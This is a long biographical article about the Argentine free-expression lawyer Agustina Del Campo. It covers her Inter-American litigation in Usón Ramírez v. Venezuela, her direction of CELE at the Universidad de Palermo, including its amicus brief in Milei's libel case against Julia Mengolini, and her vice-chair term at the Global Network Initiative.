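# Agustina Del Campo: the career of an Argentine free-expression lawyer

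## Legal training and the case of Usón Ramírez v. Venezuela

Agustina Del Campo is an Argentine human rights lawyer who directs the Centro de Estudios en Libertad de Expresión (CELE), the free-expression research centre at the law faculty of the Universidad de Palermo in Buenos Aires. Earlier in her career she litigated in the Inter-American human rights system, whose Commission in Washington and Court in San José hear complaints that states in the Americas have violated human rights. Her best documented case there is Usón Ramírez v. Venezuela, which concerned a retired general imprisoned for remarks he made on television.

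Del Campo earned her law degree at the Universidad Católica Argentina and then an LL.M., a postgraduate law degree, at American University Washington College of Law in Washington, D.C. Two short biographies, Access Now's *Agustina Del Campo* and the Inter-American Dialogue's *Agustina del Campo*, list the LL.M. as "International Legal Studies", while others list it as "International Law and Human Rights". The Access Now and Inter-American Dialogue biographies don't give dates for her degrees. According to Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, she is admitted to the bar in the city of Buenos Aires and the state of New York.

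### The Impact Litigation Project

At the Washington College of Law, Del Campo also lectured on public international law and ran the Impact Litigation Project, coordinating research and litigation in several free-expression cases. Impact litigation means bringing a case to change law or practice beyond the dispute itself. In *Impact Litigation*, a guide for the law school, Macarena Sáez (2016) distinguishes planned cases, in which activists set the goal before looking for a client, from unplanned ones, whose wider importance emerges only after they begin. She also warns of an inherent conflict between lawyers who want a precedent and a client who may want to settle, in which case the client's wishes must come first.

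The Project began in 2003 with *Copello Castillo v. Cuba*, a case about three Cubans who had hijacked a ferry near Havana to reach the United States and run out of fuel. Cuba tried and executed them within days. Students working under Claudio Grossman, then dean of the law school, took the case to the Inter-American Commission that October.

Del Campo's biographies do not give the dates when she joined and left the Project. The earliest dated record of her involvement is from 6 March 2007, when she spoke at a conference on reparations at the law school. *Reparations in the Inter-American System* (Grossman, Alvarez and colleagues, 2007), the published proceedings, lists her as the Project's coordinator.

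Her talk dealt with the difference between the Inter-American Court, which can order a state to repair the harm it has done, and the Inter-American Commission, which can only recommend that it do so. Lawyers therefore tended to save their detailed claims for the Court. Del Campo thought they should also make them at the Commission, because a government can learn from a specific recommendation what to change, and people can build on it in later domestic claims. She added that such a recommendation has value as a record even when the state ignores it.

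Her example was the Cuban case, which had gone only moderately well. The team struggled to find out what the dead men had earned. Official figures put the Cuban minimum wage below the cost of living, so the lawyers relied instead on the Court's past decisions, in which it often set such amounts by "equity". In 2006 the Commission found violations but answered with its usual formula for Cuba, without naming a law to amend or a way to compensate the families. Cuba did not reply. The litigation had taken three years, and Del Campo still judged the effort worthwhile because the Commission had printed the Project's request in its report. She and Grossman later published a book on reparations.

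### From the Commission to the Court

A complaint starts as a petition to the Commission, which decides whether to admit it. Normally the victim must have tried the domestic remedies first. If the Commission admits the petition and finds a violation, it sends the state a report with recommendations and a deadline. If the state does not comply, the Commission can take the case to the Court, provided the state has accepted the Court's jurisdiction, as Venezuela did in 1981. The victim's representatives then file their own brief, which may invoke rights the Commission left out but must stay within the facts the Commission has presented. The Court's judgment binds the state.

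Article 13 of the American Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of thought and expression, including the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds. It rules out prior censorship but allows states to hold people liable afterwards for what they have said, within limits that lawyers usually summarise as a three-part test. A clear law must set the restriction, which must serve a legitimate aim and be necessary and proportionate to that aim. The legitimate aims are protecting the rights and reputations of others, national security, public order, and public health or morals.

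### The general's remarks

Francisco Usón Ramírez, a brigadier general, served as finance minister under President Hugo Chávez. He resigned after the events of April 2002, when a coup briefly removed Chávez, and retired from the army in 2003. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Case of Usón Ramírez v. Venezuela* (2009) describes what happened next.

On 30 March 2004, a fire in a cell at Fuerte Mara, a military base, burned the soldiers inside. The journalist Patricia Poleo wrote that someone had used a flamethrower on them as a punishment. On 16 April, she and Usón appeared together on *La Entrevista*, a 5:50 a.m. interview programme. Usón, an engineering officer, explained how flamethrowers work and what procedure the army requires before anyone takes one out of storage. He said the way the equipment has to be set up was evidence of premeditation. He then added that this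 would be very serious if it were true, and much of the later litigation concerned that qualification.

The defence minister ordered a military investigation on 10 May, the same day Usón made a second appearance on the programme, and by 22 May Usón was in custody. In November a military tribunal in Caracas convicted him of slander against the National Armed Forces and sentenced him to five years and six months in prison. Article 505 of the Organic Code of Military Justice set a sentence of three to eight years for anyone who "slanders, offends, or disparages" the armed forces or one of their units. A military appeal court upheld the conviction in January 2005, and the Supreme Tribunal of Justice dismissed the last appeal on 2 June. Usón served three years and seven months before he was paroled on 24 December 2007.

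### The petition and the hearing

Héctor Faúndez Ledesma petitioned the Commission on Usón's behalf on 23 May 2005, ten days before that final ruling, and the Commission admitted the petition in March 2006. On 23 January 2007, the Impact Litigation Project asked the Commission to accept it as co-petitioner. By Sáez's distinction, this looks closer to an unplanned case, at least from the Project's side, since the Project did not seek out a client and joined a complaint that another lawyer had already framed.

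The Commission found against Venezuela in March 2008 and took the case to the Court on 25 July, after concluding that Venezuela had not complied satisfactorily. On 21 October, Faúndez Ledesma, Grossman and Del Campo filed the representatives' brief. They argued that Venezuela had detained Usón arbitrarily, punished him for legitimate expression, tried him without due process and left him no effective remedy. All three represented him at the public hearing in Santo Domingo on 1 April 2009, where Usón testified. The Court names the lawyers jointly throughout, so it is unclear from its record who drafted or argued which point.

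The team made one argument that the Commission had not. The Commission had relied on Article 13 and on the articles protecting liberty, fair trial and judicial protection, but it had not specifically invoked Article 9, which requires that a criminal offence exist in law before anyone can commit it. According to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' case sheet, *Usón Ramírez Vs. Venezuela*, the representatives raised Article 9 for the first time at the hearing. Two days earlier, the Court had received an amicus curiae brief, a legal argument from a non-party, in which the Argentine group Asociación por los Derechos Civiles relied on Articles 9 and 13 together. The judges agreed to consider the Article 9 argument because Venezuela had already had ample chance to defend the wording of its law.

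### Venezuela's defence and the Court's answer

Venezuela first tried to have the case dismissed, arguing that Usón had not exhausted his legal remedies at home. The Court rejected this because the government had not specified, while the case was still before the Commission, which remedies remained and why they would have worked.

The government's main defence followed the structure of Article 13. It said that nobody had censored Usón in advance, and that a court had held him responsible afterwards, under a properly enacted statute, for remarks that went well beyond technical comment and showed an intention to dishonour the armed forces. It argued that his former rank made the offence more serious. It also argued that discrediting the army weakened the country's security, since the public has to believe in the institution and soldiers have to trust their superiors.

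Venezuela failed the first part of the test, which requires a clear law. Article 505 did not specify what counted as slander, offence or disparagement, or whether a mere opinion was enough. It also did not require specific intent to discredit. (The English translation of the judgment has "injury" here, but the Spanish word is *dolo*, intent.) Whether a crime had taken place could therefore depend on the offended party's feelings. Venezuela's own expert told the judges that the country had no legal definition of military honour. The Court found a breach of Article 9 as well as Article 13.

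The court sided with the government on the second part. Both the Commission and the representatives had argued that the Convention protects human beings, so an army has no honour for a state to defend by restricting speech. The judges agreed that the Convention protects human beings, but held that protecting the army's reputation could be a legitimate aim whether or not the army had a right under the Convention. Venezuelan law recognised that interest, and the Convention lists reputation among the permitted grounds for restricting speech. The judges also cited European rulings that had treated the reputation of companies in the same way. Armies in the region can therefore still invoke their reputation as a legitimate aim.

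On necessity, the Court started from the principle that criminal law is the harshest tool a state has, and that a state may use it against speech only in exceptional circumstances, with the burden of proof on the accuser. It applied this principle to Usón in only a couple of sentences, relying on its earlier finding that the statute did not identify which conduct seriously damages honour, and concluded that such a statute cannot justify prison. The Court did not rule out all criminal punishment for insulting the army, and a better drafted statute would have been harder to decide on.

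In assessing proportionality, the Court weighed the army's reputation against Usón's military trial, detention, sentence, criminal record, lost income and separation from his family. It also held that state institutions must tolerate more criticism than private persons because their actions are a matter of public interest. The Venezuelan courts had convicted Usón of affirming something false, but the Court held that an opinion cannot be true or false. It found that he had given a conditional opinion, that there was premeditation if the flamethrower story was right. Someone intent on insult would be unlikely to have added that condition.

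The Court saw no need to decide the national security question, because Article 505 protected honour and the trial court had mentioned national security only when setting the length of the sentence.

Usón's rights were violated again after he left prison. His parole terms barred him from talking to the media about his own case and from attending political gatherings, and he testified that he censored himself severely as a result. Venezuela did not respond to this claim, and the Court treated it as accepted.

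### The military courts

The judgment also considered whether a military court could try Usón, who had retired the year before he spoke. Venezuela argued that a retired officer keeps his legal ties to the forces and so remains subject to military justice. The government also rejected the complaint that the army was judging an insult to itself, arguing that by this logic nobody could ever be tried for insulting the judiciary. The Court did not address that analogy. It applied its settled rule that military courts may try only serving members, and only for offences against the military order.

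It also faulted the handling of Usón's appeal because Eladio Aponte Aponte, who had ordered the investigation as military prosecutor, sat on the Supreme Tribunal chamber that heard it and had refused to step aside.

After the judges found that the tribunals lacked competence and impartiality, they declined to examine the representatives' other complaints about the trial, including the closed hearings and the rejected defence evidence. Judge Sergio García Ramírez defended that choice in a concurring opinion, writing that there is no real process when a tribunal has no authority, so there is no need to list its other faults. By the same reasoning, Usón's imprisonment violated his right to liberty.

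### The orders and what became of them

The Court gave Venezuela a year to annul the military proceedings, clear Usón's criminal record and lift the parole conditions. It gave the state a "reasonable time" to amend Article 505 and bar military courts from trying civilians and retired officers. The Court approved of a July 2008 decree that had already limited military jurisdiction to serving members of the armed forces, but wanted any conflicting rules repealed. It also told the government to publish the judgment.

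The Court awarded 40,000 US dollars of the 57,319 that the representatives had sought for pecuniary losses, and 50,000 of the 100,000 sought for moral damage, plus 20,000 for costs. The judges refused to admit a longer list of prison expenses, totalling 131,279 dollars, which arrived after the deadline. The representatives had also sought 50,000 dollars each for Usón's wife and daughter, but the Court awarded them nothing because neither the Commission nor the representatives had pleaded that the two women were victims. The Project documented spending 2,386.55 dollars on the hearing.

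Sáez, writing for the law school, says that the Court sided with many of the team's arguments. That is fair, though the team's argument about the army's honour was the main exception. Mosquera Monelos, in *Comentario al caso Usón Ramírez vs. Venezuela*, counts the case as the fifth that the Court decided against Venezuela in 2009 and sees it as a sign that the Inter-American system is working well.

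Venezuela never sent the Court the progress report on compliance that was due by 10 December 2010. Faúndez Ledesma complained three days after the deadline and again in October 2011, asking the Court to bring the case before the General Assembly of the Organization of American States as one of open contempt. The Court's secretariat sent three reminders. On 20 November 2015, six years to the day after the judgment, the judges considered five unexecuted rulings together in the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Casos El Amparo, Blanco Romero y otros, Montero Aranguren y otros* (2015). They listed the annulment, the legal reforms, the publication and the payments to Usón as still outstanding. According to Russo's *El Amparo, Blanco Romero, Montero Aranguren, Barreto Leiva, and Usón Ramírez*, the Court kept the case open and undertook to inform the General Assembly.

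Del Campo had told the 2007 conference that specific measures give a state better guidance. In this case the Court specified the article to amend, the sums to pay and the deadlines, but as of 2015 it had no evidence that Venezuela had acted on any of them. Her other claim, that a finding is worth having as a record even if the state does nothing, holds up better here. Usón's case was not unusual in lacking evidence of compliance. In the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Caso Chocrón Chocrón vs. Venezuela* (2024), about a different Venezuelan judgment, the judges noted that they had found the government in breach of its duty to report in 2015, 2016 and 2023.

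## Directing CELE and teaching law in Buenos Aires

Del Campo joined CELE as a researcher in 2012, three years after the Universidad de Palermo's law faculty founded it. She was a Fulbright scholar at Columbia University in 2015 and became the centre's director in 2016. She succeeded Eduardo Bertoni, CELE's first director and a former free-expression rapporteur of the Inter-American Commission, who left to run Argentina's data protection authority. CELE's *Annual Report 2024* lists Bertoni, by then director of a human rights centre at Del Campo's old law school in Washington, among its outside collaborators.

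Del Campo still directs CELE. Its *Informe de actividades* for 2025 lists her as director, and on 12 February 2026 she signed a court brief as director, the *Amicus Curiae en el proceso CFP 002644/2025/1 Incidente Nº 1* by Palacios Ramírez, Zara and colleagues (2026).

### Teaching and consultancies

Del Campo has also consulted for the Organization of American States, the regional body that includes the Inter-American Commission, and for Amnesty International Argentina. In May 2025 she took part in an expert consultation the Commission held in Washington on Article 13(5) of the American Convention, the clause on war propaganda and incitement to hatred.

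She teaches graduate courses at Palermo on human rights, the internet and platform law. She also helped coordinate a diploma in freedom of expression at the University of Buenos Aires. CELE has organised the diploma since 2022 with that university's human rights centre and the Inter-American Institute of Human Rights, a teaching and research body in Costa Rica. Lawyers and people from other professions take the classes online, and more than 70 people enrolled in 2024.

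### The legislative observatory and the AI tracker

CELE mostly researches how states and companies regulate speech, and presents its findings to legislators, judges and other researchers. It has no clients, whereas Del Campo worked for clients at the Impact Litigation Project. CELE had eleven staff in 2025, two more than in 2024.

CELE's largest research tool is the Observatorio Legislativo, a public database started in about 2018 that covers Latin American laws and bills affecting free expression. CELE's researchers check each text against the three-part test and review the result with an expert from the country in question. The database held 451 laws and 1,508 bills at the end of 2024, and 370 laws and 1,907 bills a year later. CELE does not explain why the number of laws fell while the number of bills rose, so the totals are a poor guide to how fast the region is legislating.

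In 2025 the observatory added a tracker for bills on artificial intelligence. Its researchers searched the legislatures of Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Guatemala, Mexico, Paraguay, Peru and Uruguay for 2023 to 2025 and found 194 bills and one enacted law.

They give each bill a main topic and up to two secondary ones. They also record whether it would amend an existing law, what kind of penalties it carries, if any, and whether its provisions pass the three-part test. A last field covers content moderation, meaning a platform's decisions to remove, demote, label or keep users' posts. A bill could affect those decisions by, for example, placing new duties on the platform. The charts on the observatory's website count only the main topic, so a bill mainly about elections that also regulates platforms would be counted under elections. The full table is free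 for anyone to download, and CELE advises readers to look at all its topic columns together.

The tracker has 194 bills and one law, so it mostly records what legislators have proposed. That is still useful to a centre that wants to comment before a law passes. Some fields also depend on legal judgement, and careful lawyers could disagree about whether a bill passes the three-part test.

In mid-2024, President Javier Milei's administration announced a unit that would monitor social media with AI to predict crimes. CELE told reporters that its earlier research on online police surveillance in Argentina and elsewhere in the region had found that the authorities often ignored the principles of legality and transparency. *El País*, *The Guardian* and *Wired* carried its comments.

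### Colleagues, workshops and visitors

Del Campo's colleagues write much of what CELE publishes. Ramiro Álvarez Ugarte, the deputy director, published an article in October 2025 on the limits of asking internet companies to take on human rights obligations voluntarily. He argued that the framework is ambiguous about whether human rights legally bind companies, and suggested that companies could turn some of their practices into binding rules. He and Matías González Mama, who coordinates the Latin American work, also traced how the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on the duties of online platforms, may have influenced bills in Latin America. Nicolás Zara follows the DSA and writes a newsletter every two months explaining it to Latin American readers. Del Campo has written with both Álvarez Ugarte and Zara.

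González Mama also chairs the comparative legislation roundtables, online meetings that CELE has held since 2021 to discuss one law, bill or court ruling at a time. The six held in 2025 each drew more than 40 people. Two dealt with the same article of Brazil's internet law, one before and one after the country's supreme court ruled on it. Others covered a Nigerian code of practice for internet companies and the Take It Down Act in the United States.

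CELE's main event is an annual workshop on internet regulation. In August 2024 it brought together 70 specialists from Latin America. The next edition, held in Buenos Aires from 22 to 24 October 2025, drew more than 150 people from five continents. It had over twenty sessions in three parallel tracks. Meta held a discussion there on legislation in Brazil, and the Global Network Initiative, of which CELE is a member, held its board meeting. In November CELE ran a separate workshop for legislators and their advisers on privacy, surveillance and AI regulation, for which 134 people registered.

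Del Campo does some of her work for the centre abroad. At a free-speech conference in Nashville in October 2025, she asked whether the global free-speech movement might be partly responsible for the difficulties the right to free speech now faces.

### Who pays for the centre

The Universidad de Palermo supports CELE. For 2025, the centre also lists funding from the Ford Foundation, Open Society Foundations, Wikimedia, Luminate (the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar) and the National Endowment for Democracy (which the United States Congress finances). CELE does not publish how much each gave.

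In her foreword to the 2025 report, Del Campo wrote that cuts in international cooperation and weaker multilateral institutions had pushed decisions about the internet towards national governments, and that philanthropy was shifting too. She said CELE had nonetheless found new donors, hired two researchers and grown for another year. Without amounts, it is impossible to tell whether the new money made up for any the centre lost.

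Wikimedia funded a study of its own platform, Wikipedia, which raises a question about the research's independence. Del Campo, Álvarez Ugarte and academics at a Spanish university examined how Wikipedia moderates content when politics is polarised. CELE discloses the grant, and at the end of 2025 the team was preparing to submit the study to a peer-reviewed journal.

### Milei's case against Julia Mengolini

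In court, CELE usually appears as an amicus. In her foreword to the report, Del Campo counts six such briefs in 2025, although the list later in the report has four. One of the four supported women journalists in a case against Colombia's president. The February 2026 brief concerned Argentina's president.

On 3 May 2023, Julia Mengolini, a journalist and the founder of the radio station Futurock, discussed Milei, then a presidential candidate, on the television programme *Duro de domar*. She said that he lived with eight dogs and was in love with his sister, and that he said so himself all the time. She quoted him as saying that his sister would be first lady if he won, then talked about the incest taboo. Milei won the election, and his sister Karina became general secretary of the presidency.

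Milei filed his complaint in 2025, while he was president. According to Argentina Reports' *Javier Milei sues Argentine journalists for libel and slander*, he did so after Mengolini accused him of orchestrating a smear campaign against her. He accused her of *injuria* under Article 110 of the Criminal Code, which covers dishonouring or discrediting a person.

Judge Sebastián Casanello closed the case, holding that freedom of expression protected the remarks because they concerned matters of public interest. Milei's lawyers appealed, and on 18 December 2025 Judge Pablo Bertuzzi, sitting alone, reopened it. Deputy Glinski's *Proyecto de Resolución* called for the Chamber of Deputies to condemn the ruling as a serious attack on press freedom. The case then went to the Federal Cassation Chamber, Argentina's highest federal criminal court below the Supreme Court.

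That court had to decide whether the case should continue. Under an objection known as *falta de acción*, a court can end a prosecution early if the alleged conduct is not a crime. Argentina narrowed Article 110 in 2009, after the Inter-American Court ruled against the country in *Kimel*, a case about a writer convicted for criticising a judge. Since then, the offence has not covered statements on matters of public interest or statements that do not assert a fact.

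The case was harder in one respect than Usón's, which Venezuela lost because its statute was vague. Article 110 is more precise. It requires intent, and the penalty is a fine, so CELE would not have got very far by arguing that the article was vague.

#### What CELE argued

CELE relied instead on a series of judgments that the Inter-American Court handed down between 2019 and 2022. In the most important, *Baraona Bray v. Chile*, the Court held that the ban on criminal prosecution for allegedly offending a public official's honour depends on the official's status, not on whether the words were of public interest. If that is right, the Argentine judges did not need to decide whether Milei's relationship with his sister was a matter of public interest, because the complainant's status was enough to rule out prosecution.

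Palacios Ramírez and colleagues wanted them to stop at the beginning, without weighing the merits, because the complaint does harm even if the journalist wins. She has to hire lawyers and live with the case, and other journalists learn to be careful about what they say about the president. Lawyers call such a case a SLAPP, a strategic lawsuit against public participation.

This argument has a gap, because the passage of *Baraona Bray* that CELE quotes is about public officials and Milei was only a candidate when Mengolini spoke. To cover candidates, CELE relied on *Ricardo Canese v. Paraguay*, a 2004 judgment about remarks on a presidential candidate, and on the principle that human rights protection should expand over time. But in *Canese* the Court told judges to weigh the candidate's reputation against the value of open debate, so they cannot decide a case on the complainant's status alone.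 CELE's rule for candidates therefore extends the case law. The extension is reasonable, given that Milei was president by the time he complained, but an Argentine court could decline to adopt it.

As a fallback, CELE applied the three questions the Court had asked in *Álvarez Ramos v. Venezuela*: whether the person was an official or candidate, whether the statement concerned public office, and whether its subject was of public relevance. CELE answered yes to each. Milei had said that his sister would take the role of first lady, which Argentine presidents traditionally give to their wives, so speculation about the two of them was also speculation about how he would organise his government. Voters may also choose a president by any standard, including a moral or religious one.

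On private life, CELE cited *Fontevecchia and D'Amico v. Argentina*, in which the Court protected a magazine that had reported on a son whom President Carlos Menem had not acknowledged. That civil case concerned a sitting president, and CELE applied it by analogy to a candidate. CELE also asked the judges to presume that speech about officials is of public interest and to resolve doubts in favour of the speaker.

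According to the brief, Milei could still sue in the civil courts or seek a correction or a public apology. CELE added that civil suits can be SLAPPs too. It said it had taken no money or advice from either side. CELE lists Lina Palacios Ramírez, a researcher at the centre, first among those who researched and drafted the brief, followed by Zara, González Mama, Álvarez Ugarte and Del Campo.

#### The other side

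Milei argues that Mengolini damaged his honour and reputation. The appeal ruling gave him a legal basis for that claim. According to PEN International's *Julia Mengolini*, the court considered that her remarks were not fully in the public interest and that defamation law could therefore apply to them.

That objection is serious because one exemption in Article 110 covers only speech of public interest, and a claim about whom a man loves seems to concern his private life. Mengolini also stated it as fact, which makes it hard to rely on the other exemption, for non-assertive statements. CELE conceded that not everything that interests the public is of public interest. But if voters may judge a candidate by any standard, it is hard to think of anything about a candidate that would stay private. CELE's narrower point, that Milei himself had brought his sister's future role into the campaign,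 is stronger.

#### The outcome so far

When CELE filed its brief, the reopened case was awaiting the Cassation Chamber's decision, and it is unclear whether the Chamber has ruled since. The Chamber has decided two similar cases in favour of journalists. Izaguirre reported in *La Justicia ratificó que las críticas a funcionarios públicos están protegidas* that the Chamber had upheld the dismissal of a complaint by a former official in Milei's government against Jorge Rial and Mauro Federico over remarks on their programme.

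The other case was Milei's own complaint against Ari Lijalad, who had written a column linking him to Nazi discourse. Two lower courts found no crime. In August 2026 the Cassation Chamber threw out Milei's appeal because his lawyer had filed it late, and on 26 November it refused to let him take the matter to the Supreme Court (Perfil, *Milei perdió otra vez en la Justicia contra el periodista Ari Lijalad*, 2026). He can still petition the Supreme Court directly. Because the appeal failed over a missed deadline, we can infer little from it about how the judges would treat Mengolini, although one of them, Alejandro Slokar, wrote in August that courts should keep officials from using criminal law to discourage journalism.

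Such cases are becoming more common. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Argentinian journalism stifled by President Milei’s public attacks, government repression* (2026) cites a count by the Argentine press group FOPEA of 11 civil or criminal actions against journalists and media outlets in 2024 and 30 in 2025. The figures cover all complainants, not just the president, and include civil suits, which CELE would still let officials bring. Milei has also filed a civil suit, seeking money and a retraction from Lijalad.

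## Board and advisory roles in internet governance

Outside CELE, Del Campo's highest office was vice chair of the Global Network Initiative (GNI), a body of technology companies, rights groups, academics and investors concerned with free expression and privacy. GNI's board decides whether companies such as Google and Meta are making a real effort to keep their promises on human rights. Access Now also lists her as a member of its board. In other roles, she has given officials non-binding advice or spoken on conference panels.

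### What GNI's companies promise

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, took part in the negotiations that created GNI in 2008. In a letter, EFF (2013) recalled that trust between internet companies and human rights groups had hit a low in 2006. Yahoo had given the Chinese government data about the journalist Shi Tao, which led to his arrest and conviction, and Google was censoring its Chinese search engine.

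By 2023 GNI had 90 members in 38 countries, divided into four groups: companies, civil society organisations, investors and academics. CELE belongs to the academic group.

All members sign up to the GNI Principles on Freedom of Expression and Privacy, which mostly cover what a company should do when a government tells it to hand over user data, remove content or restrict communications. The Global Network Initiative's *Assessment FAQ* says companies should obey the law wherever they operate, but where national law falls short of international standards, they should avoid or reduce the harm as far as they can.

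In practice, a company asks the government to put its demand in writing and explain the legal basis, then reads the demand as narrowly as possible. If the demand looks unlawful or too broad, the company can seek clarification, go to court or refuse. GNI accepts that no company can fight every demand, so each may choose its cases by severity, cost or the chance of winning.

### How the board judges a company

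An outside assessor, often a law firm or consultancy, examines each company every two to three years. GNI accredits and trains the assessors, but the company picks one of them and agrees the fee, which gives the assessor a commercial reason to be agreeable. To limit this problem, GNI bars assessors from taking a job with the company, or doing other GNI-related work for it, for 12 months afterwards.

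The assessor reviews the company's policies and then looks at about eight cases to see how the policies worked. GNI's academics, investors and rights groups suggest cases. The company and the assessor agree on the final list, and the assessor must explain why any suggestion was left out. In the assessments of 2021 and 2022, 68 of the 88 cases reflected such suggestions, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The GNI Principles at Work* (2023).

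The board then held a meeting on each company. The assessor answered questions and left. The board then questioned the company's representatives, who left before it voted in confidence. The members had to decide whether the company was "making good-faith efforts to implement the GNI Principles with improvement over time", not whether it had handled any particular case correctly. If the board finds that a company is not making such efforts, it can prescribe corrective steps, place the company under special review and eventually end its membership.

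The first of these meetings took place in Stockholm in May 2022, seven months after Del Campo became vice chair. The board considered eleven companies: Google, Meta, Microsoft, Yahoo, five telecoms operators and two equipment makers. All eleven passed, as GNI announced in *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023).

Eleven passes out of eleven are hard for an outsider to interpret. The test is about effort, which is easier to meet than a test of results, and the assessors' full reports stay confidential. GNI argues that companies talk more openly about sensitive government requests if nobody will publish what they say. That is plausible, but confidentiality means the public has to trust the board.

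Companies held 10 of that board's 22 seats in that cycle, so they were partly judging their competitors and business partners. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Board of Directors*, companies now have 12 seats, and the other three groups have 13 combined. A company may withhold trade secrets from the assessment, and a law firm checks each report for antitrust problems before the board sees it.

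### Del Campo's path to vice chair

Del Campo became CELE's alternate member on the board of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2016, the year she took over the centre. *GNI Announces Agustina Del Campo as its Vice Chair* (2021) dates CELE's membership from 2011, but CELE's 2025 report gives 2013. GNI is probably more reliable on when its members joined, but neither organisation explains the difference.

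GNI's members unanimously elected her vice chair at their 2021 annual meeting, and GNI announced the result on 19 October. She served in a personal capacity rather than on behalf of CELE. The chair was David Kaye, a former UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression.

The board had recently created the office to support the chair, executive director and staff, to help a more diverse membership grow and participate, and to give GNI more influence over regulation. Her background suited the role because most of her work had been on Latin America and the Inter-American system, while GNI's best-known companies are American and European.

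GNI grew while she was vice chair, passing 100 participants in early 2024. It is impossible to say how much of that growth was her doing, and when Kaye left, GNI credited him with expanding the membership.

Del Campo may have had little voting power. Under the Global Network Initiative's *Governance Charter*, the vice chair presides and votes only when the chair is absent. An alternate member can vote only when someone from the same group is absent or has a conflict of interest. GNI amended the charter in 2024, so these rules may not have applied when the board voted on the eleven companies. If they did, she could question companies and argue with the other members, but she would normally have had no vote.

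The board also changed the assessments towards the end of her time there. Under the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (May 2024), an Accountability Committee holds the review meetings and makes a first determination, while the board still makes the final one. GNI also split the companies into three groups to spread out the work. Fifteen companies were due for assessment in the new cycle, including Wikimedia, which funds CELE. Assessor training began in June 2024, when Del Campo was leaving or about to leave, so Wikimedia's position as both a funder and a company under assessment matters more for CELE's continuing membership than for her record as vice chair.

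### When she left

CELE's 2025 report says that Del Campo was vice chair until May 2024, but GNI's announcements point to a slightly later date. *GNI welcomes Board of Directors 2024-2027!* (2024), published on 6 May, introduced a new board but said that Kaye and Del Campo would continue in an interim capacity while the board finished its search for a chair.

Vicky Bowman, a former British ambassador to Myanmar, replaced Kaye on 24 June (GNI, *GNI welcomes Vicky Bowman as Independent Board Chair*, 2024). Usama Khilji, director of the Pakistani research and advocacy group Bolo Bhi, succeeded Del Campo as vice chair in October (GNI, *GNI welcomes Usama Khilji as Vice Chair*, 2024). Her regular term therefore seems to have ended in May, followed by an interim period that lasted at least some weeks and perhaps until October.

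Her original term ran only through March 2023, and it is unclear whether the members then re-elected her or GNI extended the term.

CELE has stayed active in GNI since then. In October 2025, the two groups jointly organised GNI's Annual Learning Forum in Buenos Aires, which opened CELE's workshop.

### Two members that walked out

EFF resigned from GNI on 10 October 2013, a few months after Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents about the agency's surveillance. The leaks showed that American internet companies were receiving secret orders they could not discuss. EFF argued that GNI depends on frank talk between companies and human rights groups, and that the companies could no longer be frank. It did not want its name on joint statements about the security of products when it could not know what a government had made the companies do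 to those products. It also doubted that even an independent audit would find out. In a press release the same day, EFF said it could no longer stand behind the credibility of GNI's company assessments.

In an email to a reporter, cited in Computerworld's *NSA surveillance revelations prompt EFF resignation from Global Network Initiative*, GNI thanked EFF for its contributions and said it had just admitted six new members and observers. It blamed government secrecy for the constraints on companies, called on governments to be more open, and said the leaks made its work more important than ever. A month earlier, it had asked 21 governments, including the United States and the United Kingdom, to report on their surveillance requests and let companies talk about them.

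This reply does not answer EFF's objection, which was that an assessor cannot vouch for a company that has to keep quiet about part of what it does. EFF's letter acknowledged that GNI opposed the secrecy, but asking governments to change the law does not fix the problem in the meantime.

The problem persisted while Del Campo was vice-chair. GNI's 2023 report on the eleven companies says that some companies are not allowed to disclose American national security letters and foreign-intelligence orders. All the assessors told the board that they had seen enough. When they could not get a document, they used other methods, such as interviewing managers or reading secure files on an employee's screen. These methods work for documents an assessor knows to ask about, but they are little help with an order that nobody in the company is allowed to mention.

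EFF still credited initiatives like GNI with making companies more aware of censorship and surveillance, and it supported the groups that chose to stay. A rights group can reasonably stay if it mainly wants access to the companies and a chance to press them on particular cases, but staying is harder to defend if the goal is to certify that users are safe from secret surveillance.

The second departure came in February 2016, the year Del Campo joined the board as an alternate. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights left over the terms on which GNI was admitting seven telecoms companies. In *Why We’re Leaving the Global Network Initiative* (2016), the centre wrote that over the previous year the board had retreated from its commitment to check whether companies complied with GNI's standards. It also thought GNI's budget of well under a million dollars a year was far too small for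 a global watchdog.

Part of this criticism no longer applied once telecoms operators had gone through the assessments, which four of them had done twice by 2022. But the board was still judging good-faith effort, so anyone who wanted a verdict on compliance would have remained unsatisfied.

### Access Now, Columbia and Carnegie

Access Now's undated profile of Del Campo lists her as a board member from Argentina but gives no dates for her term. It also lists her as an alternate board member at GNI, which suggests that it dates from before October 2021. She has therefore probably served on Access Now's board, but it is unclear when she joined, whether she is still a member, or what she has done in the role.

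She advises Columbia University's Global Freedom of Expression project as a member of its expert group. A Charles Koch Institute speaker biography, written while she was GNI's vice chair, gives the dates as "2012-present", but no other biography confirms 2012, so the start date is less certain than those of her posts at CELE and GNI. CELE's *Augustina Del Campo* mentions the group without dates, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, calls her a "guest expert" at the project. None of these descriptions suggests that she helps to run it.

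Carnegie includes her in its Digital Democracy Network, a group of researchers and activists who write about technology and politics. Her documented work for the network is her writing for two collections edited at Carnegie. Her essay "Disinformation Is Not Simply a Content Moderation Issue" appeared in *Issues on the Frontlines of Technology and Politics* (Feldstein, Abrougui and colleagues, 2021). She also wrote for *New Digital Dilemmas* (Feldstein, Alimardani and colleagues), which Carnegie presented at an event in November 2023.

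The Charles Stewart Mott Foundation paid to set up the network, with further money from the Ford Foundation and Open Society Foundations, both of which also fund CELE. Khilji, her successor at GNI, is also a member of the network. The field is small, and several of its organisations share people and funders.

### Consultations and panels in 2025

Del Campo advised two international human rights bodies in 2025, including the Inter-American Commission at its May consultation on Article 13(5). Most of Article 13 limits what a state may do to speakers, but this clause requires states to make war propaganda and incitement an offence. The Commission's interpretation of the clause therefore affects how much speech governments in the region may, or must, punish.

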